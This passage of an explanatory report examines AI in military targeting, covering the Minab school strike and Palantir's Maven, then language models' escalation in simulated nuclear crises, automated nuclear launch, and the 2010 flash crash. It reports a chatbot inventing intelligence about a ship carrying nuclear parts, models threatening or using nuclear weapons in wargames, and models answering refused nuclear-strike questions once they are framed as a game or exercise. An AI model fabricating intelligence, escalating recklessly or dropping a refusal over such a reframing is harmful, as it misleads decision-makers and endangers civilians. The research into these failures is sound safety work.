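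The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, says staff there knew the lists were out of date (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). When Hegseth then cut Bryant's office, its work on updating the lists stopped.

Old satellite imagery may explain little about the strike, although most explanations cite it. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the pitch and playground markings were already visible. Officers may have had even older images, or they may have trusted the label in the database and not looked closely.

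Several other checks could have caught the mistake:

- **Target vetting:** This procedure tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.
- **Image comparison:** Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked.
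- **Civilian-harm staff:** Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Across the department, such teams had lost about 90% of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were in the air.

### The strike and the number of dead

The American and Israeli strikes began at about 9:45 a.m. local time, on a school day. Teachers phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 Iran's state media announced that all schools were closing. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and a second followed less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties.

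The school was probably one of several points that planners had chosen to hit inside the compound, rather than a building struck by a stray missile. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight places where weapons struck the compound, including the school.

Counts of the dead range from 108 to at least 175. Iranian authorities gave the highest count to the New York Times in March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

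| Who counted | Deaths | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, 28 February | At least 108 | Bodies by the end of the day, which the doctors thought was an undercount |
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Total after several increases |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Total given to the New York Times |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
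| Airwars | 157 to 168 | The lower figure counts people identified by name, including 123 children |

The true death toll is probably close to 157. Many bodies were so badly damaged that relatives and doctors needed DNA tests to identify them, which helps explain the early confusion. The prosecutor works for a government that used the deaths for propaganda, but his revision lowered the official total. Airwars reached almost the same number by matching names across many sources.

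### Old data or too much trust in AI?

American officials first attributed the strike on the school to "human error in wartime" and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The newspaper reported on 11 March that, according to a military inquiry's preliminary findings, Central Command officers had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A week later, Albergotti's sources similarly said that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

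Albergotti's sources were former officers and people who knew about parts of the campaign. Much of their account described how target selection normally works, and they inferred from that what had probably happened at Minab. They may be right about where the mistake began, but they were in a poor position to know how Central Command's staff had used Maven that week.

Bloomberg's September account came from officials involved in the inquiry. They also described bad intelligence and outdated imagery, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Staff entered the compound into Maven along with other candidate targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

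Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Palantir has an interest in giving this answer, but Central Command officials also have an interest in blaming a supplier, and critics of Hegseth's staff cuts have an interest in blaming the cuts.

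Bloomberg's account also helps reconcile two earlier reports. Klare wrote in May that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list, while Albergotti described a list that people had compiled over decades. Both can be true if people put the compound in the database and Maven later moved it to the top of the list for 28 February.

The inquiry's report was still unpublished in late November, so the evidence for the main claims is uneven:

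| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Video of a Tomahawk hitting nearby buildings, satellite images, and a partial admission by Cooper |
| The building was visibly separate from the base | Satellite images, the school's website and online maps |
| US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House figures |
| An analyst noticed the school in 2019 | Unnamed officials, speaking to more than one news organisation |
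| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Unnamed officials, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Some staff expected Maven to detect old records | Unnamed officials, speaking to Bloomberg |
| A person made the final decision | The normal procedure, and the opinion of outsiders |

President Trump suggested in March that Iran had hit the school, and later said that nobody might ever know. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile. Airwars also records that Cooper denied that American weapons had damaged 38 other schools and medical sites in Iran, but did not include Minab in that denial.

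Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is very likely right, but a person can approve a recommendation without the time or information to judge it. Witnesses made much the same point to Congress in September (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

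### The United Nations finding

A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 reported on the strike in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

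"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also investigated a same-day strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

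The finding holds however much AI contributed, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever tools it uses. If anything, an army with Maven has less excuse for skipping checks, since software that makes checking quicker makes more of it feasible. It is harder to determine whether anyone knew of the risk, as recklessness requires. An officer who trusted the database might not have suspected a school was there, but senior officials knew that the database and the no-strike lists were out of date.

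### How software that works can still produce the wrong target

This strike could have happened even if the software had ranked and matched every target correctly. If, for example, one database entry in 500 wrongly describes a civilian site as military, a campaign that takes 13,000 targets from that database will include about 26 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 90% of these, two or three civilian sites will still be struck. If haste and staff cuts lower that rate to 50%, the number rises to 13. Even then, 99.9% of the strikes will hit military sites.

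Faster targeting leads reviewers to miss more errors because they have less time for each target, and it also increases the number of wrong entries they need to catch. With 3,000 targets instead of 13,000, there would be six wrong entries, and checks that caught 90% of them would leave fewer than one on average. The real difference might be larger, since commanders who could strike only 3,000 sites would presumably start with the ones they knew most about. Maven could therefore lead to more mistaken strikes even if each of its recommendations was as good as a human planner's.

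Reviewing a record repeatedly catches few additional errors if every reviewer relies on the same database. Three reviewers who each miss half of the wrong entries would together miss only one in eight if they worked from independent evidence. If they share a database, they will tend to miss the same entries, and up to half could get through. This may be why several reviews over the years did not correct the Minab building's entry.

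Automation bias made this worse if Bloomberg's sources are right. Palantir considered data accuracy the government's job, while some government staff thought Maven was checking it. The officer who ordered that Patriot launchers be made ready in 2003 similarly misjudged what an automated system would do.

Whether Minab is a case of premature deployment depends on which account is correct. If the March account is right, it hardly is, because planners with a paper list and the same old data could have made the same mistake. If the September account is right, the Pentagon put Maven at the centre of a very large campaign before its users understood one of its most important limits, that it didn't look for outdated records. That would be premature deployment even if the software did exactly what Palantir had built it to do, and even if Palantir knew about the limit, as it presumably did.

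Rivalry with China plays little part in either version. Maven dates from 2017 and Claude was added to it in 2024, so Hegseth's 30-day rule of January 2026 did not put either into use. The hurry in February came from the war plan.

### What a slower process would have caught

A person with a recent satellite picture and an internet connection could probably have found the school within 15 minutes. At that rate, one person working 12 hours a day would need about three weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need just over two days. Central Command's civilian-harm team had been about the right size for this before it shrank to one person, although checking every target was not necessarily part of its work.

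Extra time would not have helped if staff had spent it rereading the same database. The entry had been wrong since about 2017, and for most of the years that followed there was no time pressure. The analyst's note was available for nearly seven of those years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

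The United States has also killed many civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that if AI only copies the way the military already works, it can speed up such errors.

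### Could AI have found the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare satellite pictures of thousands of sites and search the internet for each one, which a small staff cannot do. A quick search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts have since proposed automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything that looks wrong.

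A rough calculation supports this idea. If an AI check flagged 95% of the 26 wrong entries among the 13,000 targets, but also 5% of the correct ones, it would flag about 25 civilian sites and 649 military ones. Fewer than 4% of the warnings would be correct, but people would have to review only 674 sites instead of 13,000. At an hour each, that is about 18 hours of work a day over 38 days, which two people on 12-hour shifts could cover.

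The check would still miss one or two civilian sites, and a busy officer might take the lack of a warning as proof that a target was safe to strike. Some schools and clinics have no website and do not appear on maps. Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war, so a search of Iranian websites might have failed if planners had waited until then. An enemy that knew about the check could also invent a school to protect a missile store.

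The check would still be worth having, since there was no effective check at Minab, but it would need enough people to deal with its warnings and tests of how many civilian sites the software misses. The Pentagon could have asked for such a tool before the war. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

### What has changed since

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many they missed. The change also means that AI helps check an AI system's recommendations. If both rely on the same data or language model, they may fail in the same cases.

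The Pentagon has also announced a project built on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a step towards this kind of automated checking. It is less clear what Central Command has changed in its own procedures, such as whether it has made target vetting compulsory or rebuilt its civilian-harm team. Central Command commissioned the inquiry and was still reviewing the findings in the summer, and Hegseth said only that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review. By contrast, within a month of the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained much of what went wrong.

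The strike has had political effects far beyond Minab, though it is difficult to show that it made the war longer or wider. Iran's team at the truce talks called itself "Minab 168". In November, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that new military technology was increasing the risks of escalation and miscalculation.

A different kind of AI error could have had worse consequences. Torpey describes an American special operations analyst who used a chatbot that invented a report of a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship, which could have started a confrontation with China. At Minab, the false information came from an old record rather than from the AI system itself, and the United States and Iran were already at war.

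## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

At Minab, American officers acted on a false description of a building. In a nuclear crisis, leaders would also rely on descriptions that other people and machines had prepared, and they might have only minutes to question them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models could still shape the assessments and options those humans see, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

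Researchers have tested language models in simulated nuclear crises. Some models readily threatened or used nuclear weapons, though how readily depended heavily on each simulation's rules and wording.

### Influence without launch authority

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He added that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve.

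AI could influence a nuclear crisis through early-warning systems, which already detect and track possible missile launches partly automatically. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. For example, an algorithm could recognise the pattern of a launch and report a confidence level. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train such an algorithm on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. The algorithm could then misclassify a real attack, or an odd reflection like the one that probably caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, because either could differ from its training data (distribution shift).

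Language models can also affect a crisis through intelligence summaries. A model that condenses thousands of reports may leave out an analyst's doubts or add something false. The chatbot that invented a report of a Chinese-flagged ship carrying nuclear parts had no authority over any weapon, yet American forces nearly boarded the ship.

A model could also influence which options leaders consider. Military planners usually prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare. If a model drafts that list, it can affect the decision by adding a nuclear threat or leaving out a negotiation, even though the leader chooses freely from the list.

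It is unclear how far AI has been integrated into nuclear weapons systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that integration is under way without the safety frameworks needed to manage it. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks it is too early to measure the effect on the risk of war.

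### Three models and 21 crises

The first experiments used models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat run invented countries, with a single model playing every country in each game, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. Jensen and colleagues report that most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario changed the models' choices.

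*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer game, in which language models led two invented nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

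The game also produced random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model appears 14 times because Payne counted both sides when a model played itself.

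| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and the level for strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the lower level it had chosen.

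Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down, with the other side de-escalating only 25% of the time. The 30 available actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model made one in any game.

### What a deadline did to each model

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The next table excludes self-play games from the win counts.

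| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Average action value without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action value with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

Deadlines barely changed how far Claude and Gemini escalated, but GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

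Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three open-ended games but lost all three games with a deadline. In one of those losses, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then won by threatening Claude's cities.

This is probably Payne's most useful result for anyone buying a decision-support system. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too cautious, but real crises often have deadlines, such as an ultimatum or a missile's flight time.

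Predicting an opponent is a large part of intelligence work, so the models' forecasts matter too. Most were fairly close, but between 6% and 11%, depending on the model, underestimated the opponent's action by at least 200 points. Several times a model described the danger correctly and still predicted restraint. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack on the same turn.

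### How much of the escalation came from the rules

Accidents in the games could only make a crisis worse. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and notes that they caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. Payne acknowledges this, but also cites GPT-5.2 as a model that "proved willing" to escalate to strategic nuclear war. In one of the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered several strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into an attack on cities. This is poor evidence of what the model would recommend, although it is a fair warning about the effects of accidents.

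The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but a country could devastate itself and still win. Models had little reason to make concessions under these rules, so the fact that none did is weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

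The deadline scenarios also described more frightening situations. In one, the briefing said that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and that success required "decisive nuclear action". None of the open-ended scenarios contained anything like this. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, though GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction in all four deadline scenarios.

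That briefing is the closest any of these games came to a false alarm. In one game, Gemini responded with an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. Claude began by pulling its forces back. It wrote that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it might start the war that acting was meant to prevent.

The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use may include games in which no one fired a nuclear weapon. It appears to count every game in which an action reached a value of 450, and threats against cities have values of 850 and 950. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats. According to the LessWrong critique, no model chose actions at or above tactical use in more than 11% of its moves, even with the accidents included.

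### Five answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI tested a simpler task on a far larger scale. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

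In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Almost all of these answers recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, not using them. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

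Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers on average when advising North Korea, and in 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice, since the models often reasoned from those doctrines, for instance by citing China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

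The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five runs produced the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This is a strict measure, because even an answer that a model gives 85% of the time would appear in all five runs only 44% of the time. At least four runs agreed on 67% of the prompts. More worryingly, in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%.

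A model that gives different recommendations for the same crisis is unreliable, even though nobody can say which recommendation was correct. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will receive that recommendation. It would come with a rationale and no sign that the model usually recommends something else. An officer who already favoured a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

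Human advisers also disagree, and some inconsistency is reasonable when two options are almost equally good. But an adviser can tell a leader that the choice is close, while a single answer from a model may not show this. Jensen and colleagues' method also contributed to the variation, because they shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that lets chance affect the model's wording. A setting that allowed less randomness would make the answers more alike without improving them.

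Staff could partly remedy inconsistent advice with little effort by running the same question many times and showing leaders how the answers divide. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, a majority of five runs will recommend it only about 6% of the time. However, repetition cannot remove a steady bias. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

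The fixed set of answers may also have distorted the results. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The models' alternatives mostly combined the original options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Across all four subjects, models proposed 40 alternatives. Reviewers matched 28 to the model's usual answer, while eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

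### The same model, from cautious to reckless

GPT-5.2 also took part in a third experiment, and its results across the three are hard to reconcile. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch always guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers, and in Payne's games it never chose an all-out strike. These differences between experiments are much larger than most differences between models within them.

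Touchent tested some newer models than Payne did, and they were not uniformly safer. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English-language runs when its country was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when a strike was the only way to win.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, which should have changed nothing, raised the rate to 93%. Telling it to analyse the same English prompt in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, which is plausible but hard to confirm without the training data.

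The tests also gave the models good reason to respond as if they were playing a game. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but answered when the strike was presented as a move in a board game. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2's stated reason for one of its nuclear attacks was that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". A model advising a real government might be more careful, but users could get around its refusals by calling the crisis an exercise, and military staff run exercises regularly.

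In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation depends more on the goals models are given than on the models themselves. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They put two AI-run nuclear states into a border crisis and let them describe their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. The states found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature of their game explains why their results differ from Payne's.

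If they are right, it would not be very reassuring, because governments in a crisis have objectives, and staff would naturally include those objectives when they question a model.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' behaviour to their training texts instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely reach a model's training data. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are no evidence of how human leaders would behave. That is a strong objection to using the games to predict wars, but the games are still useful to buyers of decision-support software, who need to know how the models themselves behave.

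People escalate in wargames too. The American exercise Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983 (European Leadership Network, *Play to prevent*, 2025). Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous advisers than humans. Lamparth and colleagues did compare the two, but the models they used are now obsolete.

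Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages are a weak guide to how the models a defence ministry could buy today would behave. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply under a deadline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed sharply with the language of its analysis, while several other models hardly changed. A buyer would therefore have to test each new version to learn how it behaves.

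### When belief runs ahead of the technology

Horowitz's framework helps explain why a government might adopt such a system anyway. It compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides the time after its invention into three periods.

Horowitz calls the first period the automation bias period because people see the technology as a cure-all, field it too early and stop looking for its mistakes. This period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability because armed forces may trust an algorithm with early warning, or take risks in a crisis believing that AI lets them see everything an enemy does.

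Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people underestimate it. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading ones that already worked, which probably hurt their army's performance. In the last period, called calibration, people's beliefs become accurate as they gain experience.

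Horowitz thinks the worst case is a technology impressive enough to deploy but still unreliable. This resembles the break-in period that Geist and Lohn's workshops identified, but Horowitz puts more weight on what users believe. A faulty system does little harm if everyone distrusts it. Horowitz therefore thinks very slow progress would be fairly safe, because armed forces would not adopt the technology. Very fast progress might also be fairly safe, because developers would fix the faults sooner.

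Language models may fit that description, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the models' accuracy had improved faster than their reliability. People mostly notice what a model can do at its best, so their confidence in it could grow much faster than its fitness for use in a command post.

The framework is a way of thinking about the problem, not a measurement. Horowitz drew the curve for illustration and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. Some evidence supports the psychology behind the curve. In earlier research, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it.

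Calibration will also be harder to achieve in nuclear warning than in most fields. Operators can learn how often a system raises false alarms, because each one eventually proves false, but unless an attack happens, they cannot learn how often the system would miss one or how good its advice would be.

Horowitz argues that armed forces will be careful because they want weapons that work, dislike giving up control, and test their systems strictly. The last reason looks weaker in the United States since Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

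### Why a vulnerable state might accept an unreliable system

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz argues that the less confident a government is in this capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a frightened government could install an automated launch system that it knew was unreliable. Suppose the government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival will try to destroy its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack during a crisis. A system that guaranteed retaliation would deter the attack but have a 0.2% chance of launching by mistake, so installing it would seem to cut the risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.2%. A government with submarines hidden at sea might put the chance of a surprise attack at only 0.01%, in which case the same system would make nuclear war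 20 times as likely.

Overconfidence makes this much worse. If the true chance of a mistaken launch were 2%, the frightened government would have doubled the risk it was trying to reduce. It would also have imposed that risk on its rival, which had no say in the decision.

AI can create the fear of losing nuclear forces to a first strike, as well as the supposed remedy for it. Drones and sensors linked by AI might one day track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, or follow submarines through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon, because a truck can move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors. But governments still act on such fears, and few would risk their survival on the assumption that a rival's sensors are poor.

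Faster conventional warfare also puts pressure on governments to adopt riskier nuclear policies. A government that expects to lose a war within hours may decide to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before enemy missiles land, or to let field commanders use them without further orders. Eisenhower accepted the risk of delegating this authority during the Cold War.

The historical examples mostly fit this pattern. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use. More recently, Russia, which has weaker conventional forces than the United States, announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, while the US Air Force planned for its new B-21 bomber to carry a crew. Horowitz thinks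 North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted to automate. Autocratic leaders have another motive, because machines, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse orders.

Some governments may value the loss of control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader's threat of nuclear war may be a bluff, but it is harder to dismiss if an automated system will fire regardless.

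In most race models, states hurry because they want to win. A state with vulnerable nuclear weapons may hurry to automate only to avoid being disarmed, even if it has no hope of winning. Better relations would help in both cases, but a vulnerable state would also benefit from anything that made its weapons easier to protect. Horowitz notes that a larger arsenal could reduce a state's need for risky automation, which complicates the case for arms control.

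### How AI could reduce false alarms

Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, and they returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). The clearest opportunity is more time to check a warning. If an algorithm recognises a launch two minutes sooner, a commander can wait two minutes longer for evidence from another sensor, such as the ground radars that lagged behind the Soviet satellites in 1983. Horowitz argues that extra time would also let people think more carefully and reduce the pressure to strike first because of a false warning.

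AI might also reduce the number of false alarms. In the earlier warning system example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day meant that only about 1% of alarms were real. If AI cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 and still detected 99% of attacks, about 9% of alarms would be real. That would be a large improvement, but officers would have more reason to believe each remaining false alarm and less practice in recognising one.

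The benefit also depends on how much people trust the system. During a trust gap, officers might ignore a system that correctly identified an alarm as false. But Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

The LessWrong critique of Payne proposes allowing AI only to question or veto a nuclear launch, never to start or recommend one. Such a system could not cause a nuclear war by reporting an attack that isn't happening, but it could still dismiss a real one. A state with submarines at sea could accept that risk because it could still retaliate later, but a state that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike probably could not.

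## Automated trading failures and the use of AI in finance

Trading programs interact every working day, and exchanges record their actions to a fraction of a second, whereas nobody has seen how AI advisers affect a real nuclear crisis. US regulators have reconstructed two of the worst trading failures. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the broker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million. The programs involved followed human-written rules and did not use language models, but banks and funds are now connecting AI to the same markets.

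### The flash crash, minute by minute

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index had fallen about 2.5%. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

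At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It set its program to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

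| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling, and high-frequency traders are among the first buyers |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
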